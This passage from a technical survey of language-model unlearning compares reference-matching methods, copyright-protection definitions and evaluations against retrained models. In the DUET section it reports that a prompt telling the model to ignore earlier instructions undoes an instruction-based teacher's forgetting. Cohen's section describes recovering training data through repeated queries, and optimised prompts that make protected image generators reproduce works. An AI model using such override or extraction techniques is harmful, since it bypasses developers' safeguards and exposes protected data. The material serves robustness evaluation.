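The assistant consists of the first 8 of the original model's 32 layers plus about 20 million trainable parameters. Both halves of its training have an endpoint, unlike gradient ascent. Its predictions should be flat on subjects outside the forget set, so subtracting its logits from the original model's shifts every logit by the same amount and leaves the original's predictions unchanged.

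However, the subtraction removes too much on the forget documents, because the assistant learns to predict every word in them, including words that any model would predict. If the assistant predicted a passage exactly as the original model does, the combined probabilities would be proportional to $p_{\mathrm{orig}}^{\,1-\alpha}$. At α = 1, every token in the vocabulary would be equally likely, so the grammar would be lost along with the facts. An offset between two small models avoids this because both predict the grammatical words, and those shared predictions cancel in the subtraction.

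ULD also does not specify what should replace the forgotten answer. In an example from Ji and colleagues, the document to be forgotten was about Isaac Newton, and after ten epochs the model replied that Newton was a fictional character. A model whose training data lacked only that document would be unlikely to give this answer.

Ji and colleagues tested ULD on TOFU and reported forget quality, which measures how closely the model matches one trained only on the retain set, with 1 as the ideal. ULD scored 0.99 when it had to forget 1% of the authors, 0.73 for 5% and 0.48 for 10%. In the 10% setting, its overlap with the correct answers was 42.6 on the forget set and 85.9 on the retain set, compared with 39.8 and 98.2 for the retrained model. ULD needed paraphrases of the forget documents. Without them, forget quality in the 10% setting fell below one in a million, probably because the assistant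 can only cancel wordings that it has learned to predict.

### Divergence Decoding

Merchant and Levy (2026), in *Divergence Decoding*, use two small models that train in the ordinary way, with no unlearning loss. One, $p$, has seen the forget set and the other, $q$, has not. The corrected logits are

$$\hat z=z_{\mathrm{orig}}+\alpha\,(z_q-z_p)$$

This has the same form as the correction Dine and Furon analysed for image classifiers. If $q$ gives a token a much lower probability than $p$ does, the token's probability must come from the forget set, so the correction lowers it. A second version ranks tokens by how much their logits differ between the models with and without the forget data, and suppresses the top $k$. All these methods add or compare logits token by token, so the models need a shared vocabulary or a mapping between their vocabularies.

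The training data for the small models differ between the benchmarks. On TOFU, $p$ trains on the forget and retain sets together and $q$ on the retain set alone, so $q$ is a true retrained model at a smaller scale. On MUSE, a benchmark of news articles and the Harry Potter books, Merchant and Levy used only the news, training $p$ on the forget set alone and $q$ on the retain set alone. They avoided this split for TOFU because its retain set is about nine times larger than its forget set, so the contrast between $p$ and $q$ would partly reflect how long each model had trained.

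The main TOFU test used two 1-billion-parameter models to correct Llama 3.1 8B after removing 10% of the authors. In the table, a higher memorisation score means less of the forget set is recoverable. The aggregate is the harmonic mean of the other three scores.

| Method | Memorisation | Privacy | Utility | Aggregate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.01 | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Retrained model | 0.53 | 0.98 | 1.03 | 0.78 |
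| Divergence Decoding, linear (α = 1.5) | 0.56 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Divergence Decoding, ranked (k = 20) | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Divergence Decoding, distilled | 0.51 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| Harry Potter method | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.94 | 0.56 |
| ULD | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| δ-unlearning | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.13 | 0.28 |

The linear version comes very close to the retrained model on all three scores. The ranked version has the highest aggregate score, above even the retrained model's, but this makes it a worse match because it has removed more than retraining would. Its privacy score has also dropped. Merchant and Levy illustrate why this can matter with a financial model that has to forget the 2008 crisis so that an analyst can test it on earlier data. If investors at the time put the chance of a recession at 20%, a model that had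 unlearned too much would give a lower figure.

Merchant and Levy got the poor results for ULD and δ-unlearning when they reran both methods on a large model that the original papers didn't use. The reruns show that the older methods did not transfer easily to the new setting, but they don't disprove the published results.

The linear version's privacy score was only 0.53 at α = 1, peaked near α = 1.5, and fell to 0.64 at α = 3, as the correction overshot. With 3-billion-parameter auxiliaries, the best α was about 1.2. The change computed from the smaller pair apparently has the right direction but is too small, as it was with the partly trained proxies in Dine and Furon's experiments. Merchant and Levy could find the best α because the benchmark came with a retrained model. A developer without one would have to guess α or assume that a benchmark's value carries over.

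At the other extreme, they replaced the small models with trigram models, which predict each word from the two before it. These worked surprisingly well on some MUSE tests but failed almost entirely on TOFU. Trigram models can detect a passage copied from the forget set, but not a fact from it that has been reworded.

Both benchmarks also simplify the task by introducing the forget data through fine-tuning. A developer can make both auxiliaries by fine-tuning any small pretrained model twice. If the forget data were part of the pretraining corpus, an off-the-shelf small model might have seen them too. Both auxiliaries would share some of that knowledge, which would cancel out of the difference between them. The developer would then need to pretrain a small model without the data, which takes far less compute than retraining the large one but still requires the corpus.

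### Changing the outputs or changing the weights

Applying an offset at inference doesn't change the large model's weights, so anyone who obtains them can run the model without the correction. The provider also has to keep running the small models. If the large model has $N$ parameters and each of two small models has $n$, compute per token increases by a fraction of about $2n/N$, which is 20% for a 10-billion-parameter model with two 1-billion-parameter models.

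Alternatively, the developer can treat the shifted outputs as a reference and distil them into the weights. Merchant and Levy did this with the linear version by minimising KL(student ‖ teacher) on the forget set alone. By their formula, for an 8-billion-parameter model, 1-billion-parameter auxiliaries and ten epochs, distillation takes less compute overall once the model has processed about 130 times as many tokens as the forget set contains. The distilled model in the table matched less closely, scoring 0.89 on privacy instead of 0.95, but it still did better than the other methods that change weights.

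*Towards Efficient and Effective Unlearning of Large Language Models for Recommendation* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) had already combined this approach with the Harry Potter subtraction. Their method, E2URec, is for language models that read a list of films or books a user has liked and answer "Yes" or "No" to whether the user will like a new one. The forget set is the data of users who ask for deletion. Wang and colleagues fine-tune a copy of the original model on those data and use the same subtraction formula to build a *forgetting teacher*. Unlike Eldan and Russinovich, they keep the teacher's full distribution. The student matches it on the forget set by minimising KL(teacher ‖ student), and matches the original model on the retain set. Training changes only added weights, which are about 0.7% of the total.

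Suppose the original model gives "Yes" a logit of 2 and "No" a logit of 0, so its confidence in "Yes" is 88%. If further training raises the logit for "Yes" to 2.5 and lowers the one for "No", then with α = 2 the teacher's logits are 1 and 0, and its confidence is 73%. Training the copy for longer would lower the teacher's confidence further. The formula doesn't tie the size of this drop to the effect of retraining. If many other users with similar tastes liked the same film, a retrained model might stay near 88%.

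Wang and colleagues measured the distance to a retrained model, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two models' answers on the forget set. With T5-base, a model of about 220 million parameters, the divergence was 1.91% on film ratings from MovieLens and 0.90% on book data from GoodReads. The closest competing method reached 2.03% and 1.66%. Without the forgetting teacher, the same procedure gave 2.62% and 1.25%, so the teacher reduced the divergence by a little over a quarter. The paper doesn't report the original model's divergence from the retrained one, so it's unclear how much there was to remove. The answers also had only two options, which makes them much easier to match than free text.

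### An instruction as the teacher

Some recent methods need no second model because they change how the original one runs. *DUET* (Zhong, Yang and Zhu, 2026) puts an instruction before each question. For the Harry Potter books, the instruction is to act as an assistant that has unlearned the series and to answer as if it had never known it. The model with the instruction is the teacher, and the student learns to give the same response without it.

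The student matches raw logits rather than probabilities, and only for the tokens that the teacher ranks highest. With $c$ for the instruction, $x$ for a question and $C_K$ for the teacher's top $K$ tokens, the loss is

$$\sum_{x\in F\cup R}\;\sum_{k\in C_K(x)}\ell\big(z_{\theta,k}(x),\,z_{\mathrm{orig},k}(c,x)\big)$$

where $\ell$ is a distance that grows with the square of small differences and only linearly with large ones. Zhong and colleagues chose $K$ = 1,000. A single token gave too little information and hurt performance on other subjects, while 5,000 tokens added noise and weakened the forgetting. Training used just 100 questions about the books and 100 about other subjects, and no answers from the books.

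They tested Llama 3.2 3B on 500 questions about the series. The table shows how much its answers overlap with the correct ones, before and after adding a prompt that tells the model to ignore any earlier instructions.

| Model | Normal prompt | With the override |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 40.0 | 40.6 |
| Original with the instruction (teacher) | 4.5 | 37.6 |
| DUET | 6.0 | 7.3 |

The teacher's apparent forgetting nearly disappears when the user overrides the instruction, but the student's doesn't, because the student has no instruction to override. The student's score on the MMLU knowledge test stayed at about 61.5%, but its overlap on retain questions fell from 84.3 to 78.3.

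The teacher refuses to answer, whereas a retrained model has no reason to refuse. In Yuan and colleagues' TOFU experiment, the retrained model usually made something up. The student learns the teacher's refusals, so its top-ranked tokens after training include "None" and "Unfortunately". Zhong and colleagues intend this because they consider a clear refusal better than misinformation. The student must also still recognise what belongs to Harry Potter in order to refuse only those questions.

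The wording of the instruction also affects the result. "Do not answer any question" produced a student that forgot less and retained less than the one from the tailored instruction. Its overlap was 15.7 on MUSE's own 100 forget questions, compared with 4.3 for the tailored instruction, and 50.5 on the retain questions. When the test used passages to complete, the student's overlap on retain passages was 55.3, compared with 65.8 for the original model. Zhong and colleagues fixed this by training on passages instead of questions. DUET's evaluation did not include a retrained model.

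### Flattened attention

At each layer, a language model's attention mechanism decides how much each earlier token contributes to the current prediction. It scores the earlier tokens and turns the scores into weights with a softmax. Zare Zade, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need for Unlearning*, build a teacher by dividing the scores by a temperature τ greater than 1:

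$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\tau\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the usual query, key and value matrices and $d_k$ is the length of a key. Suppose three earlier tokens have scores of 4, 0 and 0. Their weights are normally 0.96, 0.02 and 0.02. At τ = 2.3, the value used in one of the TOFU tests, they become 0.74, 0.13 and 0.13. The teacher reads the prompt less selectively, while everything else in the model remains the same. The student, without the smoothing, then minimises KL(teacher ‖ student) on the forget set, together with a retain loss.

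The approach relies on smoothing affecting factual recall more than grammar. GPT-4o divided the words in TOFU's forget answers into *factual tokens*, which carry the information, and *function tokens* such as "is" and "the". As τ increased, the negative log-likelihood rose much faster for factual tokens. Smoothing only layers 6 to 8 had a similar effect, and a teacher made that way worked nearly as well. Recalling a fact seems to require precise attention to particular earlier words, whereas grammar can tolerate some smoothing. The teacher can therefore still write a sentence, which makes it more natural than a uniform distribution.

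However, the smoothed teacher is uncertain because it processes the question poorly, and its weights still contain the answer. A retrained model would process the question normally and produce a plausible answer about, say, an unknown author's birthplace, using words in the question that smoothing may blur. The developer must also choose τ, and large values produce incoherent text.

Zare Zade and colleagues compared the result with retrained models on MUSE, using 7-billion-parameter models. The table shows results for the version with a KL retain loss. On the first two measures, the best score is the one closest to the retrained model's, which is not necessarily the lowest.

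| | Original | Retrained | Attention Smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| News: verbatim recall of forget texts | 57.9 | 20.2 | 8.8 |
| News: answers about forget texts | 64.4 | 32.8 | 46.8 |
| News: answers about retain texts | 55.5 | 56.0 | 52.2 |
| Books: verbatim recall of forget texts | 99.7 | 14.4 | 5.3 |
| Books: answers about forget texts | 47.1 | 30.3 | 28.6 |
| Books: answers about retain texts | 69.1 | 68.7 | 62.5 |

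On the news articles, the model recites less than a retrained model would but answers more questions correctly. On the books, its answers come close to the retrained model's, though it again recites too little. The retrained model scores 30.3 on the book questions, while DUET, which refuses nearly all of them, scores 4.3. The two scores come from different models, but DUET's is probably far below what retraining would produce.

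### Resetting one logit

Vasilev, Herold and colleagues (2025), in *Unilogit*, change the original model's output at one token per position, namely the token that actually comes next in the forget text. If that token has index $k$ and the vocabulary has $V$ tokens, its new logit is

$$\tilde z_k=\ln\frac{\sum_{i\neq k}e^{z_i}}{V-1}$$

and the other logits stay the same. After the softmax, token $k$ has a probability of exactly $1/V$, and the others share the rest in their old proportions. The method recomputes this target from the current model at every step, on the theory that the current model gets closer to the retrained one as training proceeds. It needs no setting for how far to push the token down, unlike an earlier method, UnDIAL, which subtracts a fixed amount from its logit.

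Vasilev and colleagues keep the other logits, arguing that a small forget set from the same source should barely affect them. The argument is weaker for token $k$. In the three-token example from the first section, with a vocabulary of 32,000, Unilogit's target is about 0.00003, 0.5 and 0.5, compared with the retrained model's 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The target is 4.5 nats from the retrained model, while the original model was 0.52 nats away. The error is worst for function tokens and for names that the answer repeats from the question, because a retrained model would predict these with confidence.

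The old proportions can also preserve clues. If the original model gives "Ron" 60%, "Hermione" 39% and everything else 1%, resetting "Ron" leaves "Hermione" with 97.5%. The Harry Potter subtraction failed in the same way in case B. Only other passages, where "Hermione" is the next word, would correct this error.

For the forget loss, Unilogit uses KL(student ‖ target), which Vasilev and colleagues call reverse KL. They argue that it penalises the student for staying confident in a token that the target considers improbable. In their ablation, it gave better unlearning than KL(target ‖ student). Garber and Tirer found that the same direction stalls on well-memorised tokens, but the gradients suggest that both findings can be right. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes down token $k$'s logit, for a vocabulary of 32,000.

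| Student's probability for token $k$ | KL(student ‖ target) | KL(target ‖ student) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.59 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 1.13 | 0.90 |
| 0.998 | 0.033 | 0.998 |

The reverse direction pushes more strongly on tokens the model has learned moderately well and barely at all on tokens it is nearly certain of. Which loss works better may therefore depend on how thoroughly the model has memorised the forget set.

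On MUSE's news articles, Vasilev and colleagues found that their method balanced forgetting and retention better than UnDIAL and the other methods they tried. They also found that its targets and the resulting outputs were more accurate than those of earlier methods, as measured by KL divergence.

### How uncertain should a knowledge token be?

Attention Smoothing and Unilogit both require a choice of how much uncertainty to create, without a retrained model for comparison. *What Should LLMs Forget* raises entropy only at knowledge tokens. This spares the grammatical words that Unilogit suppresses, but a developer must still choose how much to raise the entropy. The developer could again use facts that the model has never encountered, this time to measure entropy instead of loss. If the retain set contains no information about a forgotten author's birthplace, the model should be about as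 uncertain of it as of a newly invented author's birthplace.

Two models can have the same entropy but make different predictions. The distributions 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 both have an entropy of 1.03 nats, but they favour different tokens, and the KL divergence between them is 0.27 nats. If the first token is the forgotten city, a model with the first distribution still outputs it half the time, compared with a fifth of the time for the second.

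## Will any model that never saw the data do, even one from another family?

Most of the stand-ins so far try to approximate the retrained model. A weaker aim is to make the unlearned model behave like some useful model that never saw the forget set, whoever built it. Georgiev and colleagues observe that the usual definition of approximate unlearning is a special case of

$$\Delta\big(U(A(D),F),\,\mathrm{safe}(F)\big)\le\varepsilon$$

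where Δ measures the divergence between two distributions of models, and safe(F) is any distribution of useful models that does not depend on the forget set. Setting safe(F) to $A(D\setminus F)$ gives the retrained model again. A different training procedure or an ensemble of models would also qualify, and KLoM works with any such choice.

This definition is so permissive that a developer could satisfy it by deleting the original model and deploying the reference instead. Matching is useful only if the original is better than the reference at something. The developer then wants the original to match the reference on the forget set without acquiring the reference's other weaknesses.

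### Near access-freeness

The best-developed version of this idea comes from copyright. Under US law, someone who claims infringement must show that the defendant had access to the work and that the two works are substantially similar. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, turned this into a definition called *near access-freeness*. For each protected work $C$, the developer names a *safe model*, $\mathrm{safe}_C$, that trained without access to $C$. A generative model $p$ is $k$-near access-free if, for every prompt $x$ and every work $C$,

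$$\max_y\,\log_2\frac{p(y\mid x)}{\mathrm{safe}_C(y\mid x)}\le k$$

where $y$ ranges over the complete outputs that $p$ can produce. No output may be more than $2^k$ times as likely as it would be from the safe model. The condition works in one direction only, so $p$ may give an output far less probability than the safe model does, whereas (ε, δ)-unlearning limits the difference both ways. It also concerns only outputs. Vyas and colleagues acknowledge that a model could meet it with the entire training set encoded in its weights.

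Adding up the inequality over any set $E$ of outputs gives the *event bound*:

$$p(E\mid x)\le 2^k\,\mathrm{safe}_C(E\mid x)$$

Let $E$ be the set of outputs substantially similar to a certain poem. If $k$ is 3 bits and the safe model produces such an output with probability one in a million, then $p$ does so with probability at most eight in a million.

But the allowance grows with the length of the text. Half a bit per token comes to 50 bits over 100 tokens, which is a factor of $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$. Multiplying a probability of one in a million by this factor gives a bound of about a billion, which rules nothing out because no probability exceeds 1.

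How much this matters depends on what the developer wants to remove. The safe model's probability of producing an exact passage falls with every token. If it gives each token a probability of one in eight, a passage of 100 tokens has a probability of $2^{-300}$, and an allowance of 50 bits raises that to at most $2^{-250}$. But a model can state an author's birthplace anywhere in a 100-token answer and in many wordings. If the safe model guesses the birthplace correctly one time in a hundred, the same allowance permits a model that always gets it right. The definition therefore works much better for preventing verbatim copying than for removing knowledge.

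Vyas and colleagues also give a version that uses the KL divergence, which limits the average log-ratio instead of the maximum. The average can be small even when a few outputs have very large ratios, so the event bound then holds only if the log-ratio is rarely far from its average.

### Two safe models from two halves of the data

Training a safe model for every protected work would take as many retrainings as there are works. Vyas and colleagues need only two. They split the training data into two *shards*, with each work in only one of them, and train the models $q_1$ and $q_2$ on one shard each. For any work, at least one of the two models never saw it. The protected model combines them:

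$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{\min\{q_1(y\mid x),\,q_2(y\mid x)\}}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose $q_1$ recites a memorised poem half the time, $q_2$ recites a different poem half the time, and otherwise both produce the same varied text. Each poem has zero probability under the other model, so the minimum removes both. The varied text remains with half of the total probability, and rescaling doubles it. No output is then more than twice as likely as under the safe model, so $k$ is 1 bit. In general,

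$$k_x\le-\log_2\big(1-\mathrm{TV}(q_1,q_2)\big)$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' probabilities for the prompt $x$. If a work can appear in up to $m$ training examples, $m+1$ shards guarantee that at least one model has not seen it.

Vyas and colleagues tested this on small language models, each trained on one half of a collection of web text. The average bound per token was 13% of the token's entropy for models with 125 million parameters and 7% for models with 350 million. The combined models also predicted text slightly better than the models trained on one half. That comparison doesn't show how much quality a developer loses by splitting the data.

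For images they used a different procedure, which keeps the model trained on all the data but rejects any sample that is more than $2^k$ times as likely under that model as under either shard model. They added many copies of two pictures to CIFAR-10, making up about 2% of the training set. With $k$ at 500 bits, the procedure rejected 3.5% of samples, and none of 2,000 samples that passed reproduced either picture. Even at 500 bits, the bound rules out an exact copy, because they estimate that a typical CIFAR-10 picture has a probability of around $2^{-7680}$. It doesn't rule out a close imitation, which has many more possible forms.

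Sharding would provide a reference model before anyone asks for deletion. If the whole forget set is in one shard, the other shard's model can be used as the reference immediately. But that model trained on only half the data, so it has the weaknesses of any undertrained reference. If the forget set is spread over both shards, both models have trained on part of it.

### How a protected model can still recite a work

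*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2026) proves that near access-freeness does not prevent verbatim copying. One proof uses the fact that the bound $k_x$ in the two-shard construction depends on the prompt. Suppose a training procedure stores every work in a lookup table under a description of its ideas, which copyright does not protect. A user then types the description of a picture book from the first shard.

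1. The model $q_1$ finds the entry and recites the book with a probability of 1. Every other text has a probability of zero.
2. The model $q_2$ has no such entry and falls back on an ordinary language model, which gives the exact text of the book a tiny probability, say $2^{-300}$.
3. The minimum of the two is $2^{-300}$ for the book and zero for everything else.
4. Rescaling raises the book's probability to 1.

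This does not contradict the theorem, because $k_x$ is 300 bits on this prompt and the event bound then permits anything. Cohen's training procedure is artificial, but a real model that has memorised a text can also be nearly certain of it. The method works in the example with the two poems because the shard models share plenty of other text. When they share almost nothing, the memorised work may be all that is left to output.

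A fixed limit $k$ for all prompts would prevent this failure, but it applies to each answer separately, and a user can ask many questions. In Cohen's second proof, the safe model answers every prompt with a random bit. The protected model does the same, except that when the prompt is the number $i$, its answer is slightly more likely to match the $i$th bit of the training data. With $k=0.1$, it can give the correct bit 53.6% of the time. A user who repeats the question 5,400 times and takes the majority answer has less than a one-in-a-million chance of getting that bit wrong, and can recover the entire dataset one bit at a time.

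Cohen also discusses experimental evidence from an attack by Li, Shen and Kawaguchi on image generators with this kind of protection. When they used a protected picture's original caption as the prompt, a single attempt produced an infringing image 0.40% of the time, and choosing the best of many attempts raised this to 13.64%. With optimised prompts, the figures were 8.52% and 77.36%. Cohen considers this strong evidence of a weakness, but notes that the original theorem does not directly cover the attacked system, which accepted a fixed share of samples instead of applying a fixed threshold.

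Cohen's own definition compares entire interactions, so it accounts for repeated questions and the user's own knowledge. If a user would copy a work with probability at most β when using a model trained without that work, the same user must copy it with probability at most κ when using the real model. Differentially private training meets this standard if at most one training item derives from any protected work, but κ is then roughly β multiplied by $e^{\varepsilon}$ and by the number of protected works. With ε = 5 and 200,000 works, that is a factor of about 30 million, and Cohen regards the result as mostly of theoretical interest.

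### Access at second hand

Legal scholars and computer scientists have also questioned whether "trained without the work" is the right condition. In *Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?* (2024), Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues argue that it is both too lenient and too strict. For example, Andy Warhol made 16 portraits of the singer Prince from a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith. A model trained on the portraits but not the photograph would count as safe for the photograph, yet it could reproduce what was original in it. They consider the condition too strict because the law lets anyone reuse facts and ideas, and often allows parody, while keeping a model close to one that never saw a work restricts these legitimate uses as well.

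Elkin-Koren and colleagues show why it is hard to solve the second problem with a safe model that was trained on the work but learned only what the law permits. Suppose the safe model for novel A has learned A's ideas, while the safe model for novel B has not. The protected model must stay close to both. An output that uses A's ideas is improbable under B's safe model, so the protected model has to avoid it, even though the output copies nothing from B. To allow such outputs, the developer would have to let every safe model learn from A.

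Cohen agrees that no formula can capture the whole of copyright law, but replies that nobody had proposed this. Since any formal condition will be wrong in some cases, Cohen would rather have one that is too strict than one that fails to prevent infringement. Cohen takes more seriously the objection from Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann that a defendant who copied a work cannot escape liability by showing that they would otherwise have copied it from somewhere else. Cohen concedes this, and concludes that near access-freeness helps only by making similar outputs unlikely.

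The same can happen outside copyright. A reference model that wasn't trained on a person's medical file may have been trained on a news article that quotes it.

### A clean model as a limit instead of a target

He, Hayase and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Decoding*, applied near access-freeness with a safe model from another family. Comma 7B is a language model trained on public-domain and openly licensed text. They used it to restrain Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 4 Scout, all of which recited passages from protected novels. The method requires no training. At each step it looks for the distribution closest to the large model's whose KL divergence from the safe model is within an allowance $k_t$. The solution is a weighted geometric mean:

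$$p_t\propto p_{\mathrm{safe}}^{\,w}\;p_{\mathrm{large}}^{\,1-w}$$

where $w$ is just large enough to meet the limit. When the two models roughly agree, $w$ is zero and the large model's prediction stands. When the large model is nearly certain of a continuation that Comma considers improbable, $w$ increases. Any unused allowance carries over to later steps. If the large model predicts the prompt itself much better than Comma does, which suggests memorisation, the allowance starts lower.

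The allowances in the experiments ranged from 0.1 to 20 bits per step, over 200 tokens or 800 bytes, so the total was never below 20 bits, which corresponds to a factor of about a million. The evidence of protection therefore comes more from the measurements than from the theorem. The table shows results for settings that eliminated at least 75% of the difference in copying between the large model and Comma. The middle column gives the share of claims in generated biographies that web searches supported.

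| Model | Supported claims | Fluency (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Comma 7B alone | 16% | 4.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, limited by Comma | 52% | 4.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, limited by Comma | 49% | 4.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout, limited by Comma | 56% | 4.5 |

These results are a good reason not to assume that any clean model will do as a training target. A student that matched Comma perfectly on the biography prompts would also get 84% of its claims wrong or unsupported, even though it was never meant to forget those people. He and colleagues avoid most of this damage because their method tolerates moderate disagreement between the two models. They found that the largest divergences occurred mainly on passages from protected novels, and much less on biographies or new stories. A method that allows moderate disagreement can therefore remove much of the recitation while leaving many ordinary differences in knowledge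 alone, whereas a matching loss penalises both.

### Different vocabularies

Models from different families usually divide text into different tokens. One might split "Hogwarts" into "Hog" and "warts", and another into "H", "og" and "warts". The two models then predict at different points in the text and assign probabilities to different sets of tokens. The KL divergence compares probabilities for the same outcomes, so it is undefined between these models.

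A developer can avoid the problem by training the student on text that the reference generates. However, if the reference divides its probability equally among ten cities, a single answer includes only one of them, and the student may learn to give that answer with confidence. The developer would need to sample many answers to each question to recover the distribution. In ordinary distillation, *TokAlign* (2025) reports significantly better results from adapting the vocabulary and matching token probabilities than from training on the teacher's text.

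Several other distillation methods compare probabilities across vocabularies. *Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation via Byte-Prefix Marginalization* (2026) reviews them and describes what each one loses. Some of these losses would be serious in unlearning:

- Universal Logit Distillation sorts each model's probabilities from highest to lowest and compares them rank by rank. If the original model gives "Seoul" 90% and the reference gives "Busan" 90%, with the same probabilities further down, the loss is zero and the student keeps the answer it was supposed to forget.
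- GOLD directly compares the tokens that occur in both vocabularies. Sreenivas, Hanasoge and colleagues (2026), in *X-Token*, found that important tokens outside the common vocabulary can end up suppressed. In a forget set, these could include unusual names.
- Approximate likelihood matching, from *Universal Cross-Tokenizer Distillation via Approximate Likelihood Matching* (2025), compares the probability that each model gives to the same stretch of text. This can show how unlikely the forgotten answer should become, but a single number cannot show what should replace it.

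Converting both models' predictions into probabilities for the next byte avoids these losses. All text consists of bytes, each with 256 possible values, so every model has the same list of outcomes. *Cross-Tokenizer LLM Distillation through a Byte-Level Interface* (2026) uses bytes for training, and He and colleagues use them to combine Comma with the large models. Their conversion is exact because it adds up the probabilities of all the token sequences that fit the text so far. It takes more steps than predicting tokens, since an English token is about four bytes long. *CSD* (2026) stays closer to tokens and compares continuations that represent the same text in both vocabularies.

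### Unlearning with another family's models

The closest unlearning experiment comes from Merchant and Levy, who repeated Divergence Decoding with auxiliary models from other families. They matched each auxiliary token to the large model's vocabulary by spelling, shortening the token if there was no exact match until they found one. A change to one auxiliary token's score applied to every compatible token in the large model, so lowering the score of "Paul" could also lower that of "Paula". The table gives their TOFU results for Llama 3.1 8B.

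| Auxiliary models | Aggregate, linear | Aggregate, ranked | Utility, linear | Utility, ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B (same family) | 0.78 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.79 |

These scores don't support Merchant and Levy's description of the results from other families as close to those from the same family. All six aggregates are below the 0.63 that gradient ascent achieved in the same test, and utility fell in every case. The spelling-based mapping may partly explain this, and a byte-level version might do better.

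Even this experiment is easier than matching another family's model directly, because the subtraction cancelled whatever the two auxiliaries had in common, which can't happen with a single reference. No published experiment appears to train a language model to match, on the forget set, a model from another family that never saw the data.

### Style, refusals and provenance

A direct match would copy how the reference answers as well as the gaps in its knowledge. Suppose the original model replies in short paragraphs, while the reference tends to use bulleted lists and refuses many questions about living people. After training on the forget set, the student might answer questions about one author with a list or a refusal, and questions about every other author with a paragraph. An outsider could then guess which author the developer had removed, without knowing anything about that author.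 This is an inference from how matching works, and nobody seems to have tested it. Also matching the reference on some unrelated prompts would make the change less conspicuous, but the student would copy more of the reference's weaknesses.

The developer also has to know that the reference never saw the forget data. Choosing a model from another company doesn't guarantee this, since companies collect much of the same public text. Llama and Qwen come from different developers, but both reproduced passages from protected novels in He and colleagues' tests. If a developer used one as the reference for making the other forget those novels, the student would learn to keep some of the passages.

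Vyas and colleagues suggest obtaining a clean model by training only on data from before the work existed. The training data of a model finished in 2023 cannot include a novel written in 2025, but the model will also lack any other information about 2025. They also suggest training on a smaller collection that people have checked carefully. Cohen warns that a licence for each document isn't enough, because a licensed parody can contain protected text from the original. Checking for such borrowings might be feasible for tens of thousands of items, but Cohen calls it hopeless for a collection large enough to pretrain a general-purpose model.

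A model from another family is easiest to trust as a reference when the forget data were never public, such as a company's customer records, or are newer than the model. Famous books and widely reported facts are the hardest cases, because copies, quotations and summaries of them are all over the web.

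## Does agreement on the tested prompts show that the knowledge is gone?

A developer can match the reference on only a limited list of prompts, wherever the reference comes from. An unlearned model might reproduce the reference's outputs on that list and still give the forgotten answer when someone words the question differently. Testing for this requires a retrained model and *held-out prompts*, which are prompts about the forgotten content that no training or unlearning loss has used. Yang and Yeung built both for small language models.

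### Invented facts in 45 small models

Yang and Yeung used nine open models of up to 1.7 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, SmolLM2, Pythia, GPT-2 and OLMo-2 families, with five random seeds each. For each of the 45 combinations of model and seed, they continued the base model's pretraining on Wikipedia text mixed with eight invented facts, each phrased three ways. Four of the facts were the forget set, and the other four belonged to the retain set. The retrained model received the same training without the four forget facts.

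If no facts had to be retained, a developer could go back to the base model, which never saw the forget facts. But going back raises the negative log-likelihood of the retained facts to 6.6, compared with 2.4 for the retrained model.

The study compared 820 unlearned models from five methods. *KL reversion*, a form of reference matching, trains the original model to match the base model on the forget prompts and to keep its own outputs on the retain prompts. *Gradient ascent* and a gentler variant, *negative preference optimisation* (NPO), lower the probability of the forget answers while training on the retain set. The last two methods restrict how the weights can change. *Task-vector negation* trains a copy of the base model on the forget facts alone, then subtracts a multiple of the resulting weight change from the original model. The *mask* method switches off selected weights in the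 model's feed-forward layers.

Researchers usually judge such models by their KL divergence from the retrained model on the trained prompts. KL reversion and task-vector negation did well by that measure, at 2 to 4 nats, while gradient ascent and NPO did worse, at 5 to 7 nats.

Yang and Yeung then gave the models held-out paraphrases. They measured how far each forgotten fact's negative log-likelihood had moved from the base model's, and did the same for invented facts that none of the models had trained on. In the unlearned models that the usual measure rated as adequate, the forgotten facts scored an average of 2.82 nats below the never-learned level (confidence interval 2.48 to 3.16), a factor of about 17 in probability. If a model gave a never-learned answer a probability of 0.1%, it would give a forgotten one about 1.7%. The model would still rarely produce the forgotten answer, but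 nothing would have raised that answer's probability in a model that had never seen the fact.

In 15 of the cells, Yang and Yeung compared two ways of choosing the unlearned model. Choosing the one with the best score on trained prompts gave worse results than also taking held-out prompts into account.

| Choice of unlearned model | KL from retrained, trained prompts (nats) | Distance from retrained, held-out prompts (nats) |
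|---|---|---|
| Best on trained prompts | 1.55 | 5.17 |
| Held-out prompts taken into account | 3.56 | 0.80 |

Yang and Yeung acknowledge that the 0.80 is partly a result of selecting for that quantity. That selection does not explain the 5.17, which comes from the models that most developers would have picked.

### Why the forgetting stays narrow

A KL loss compares two models only on the training prompts, so the models can still differ on others. For example, a model might have one weight that adds 3 to the correct answer's logit in every phrasing and another that adds 1 only in the phrasing used in training. Its logit is then 4 on the trained prompt and 3 on a held-out one. If the reference's logit is 0, gradient descent lowers both weights by 2, to 1 and −1. The model now matches the reference exactly on the trained prompt, but its logit on the held-out prompt is still 1.

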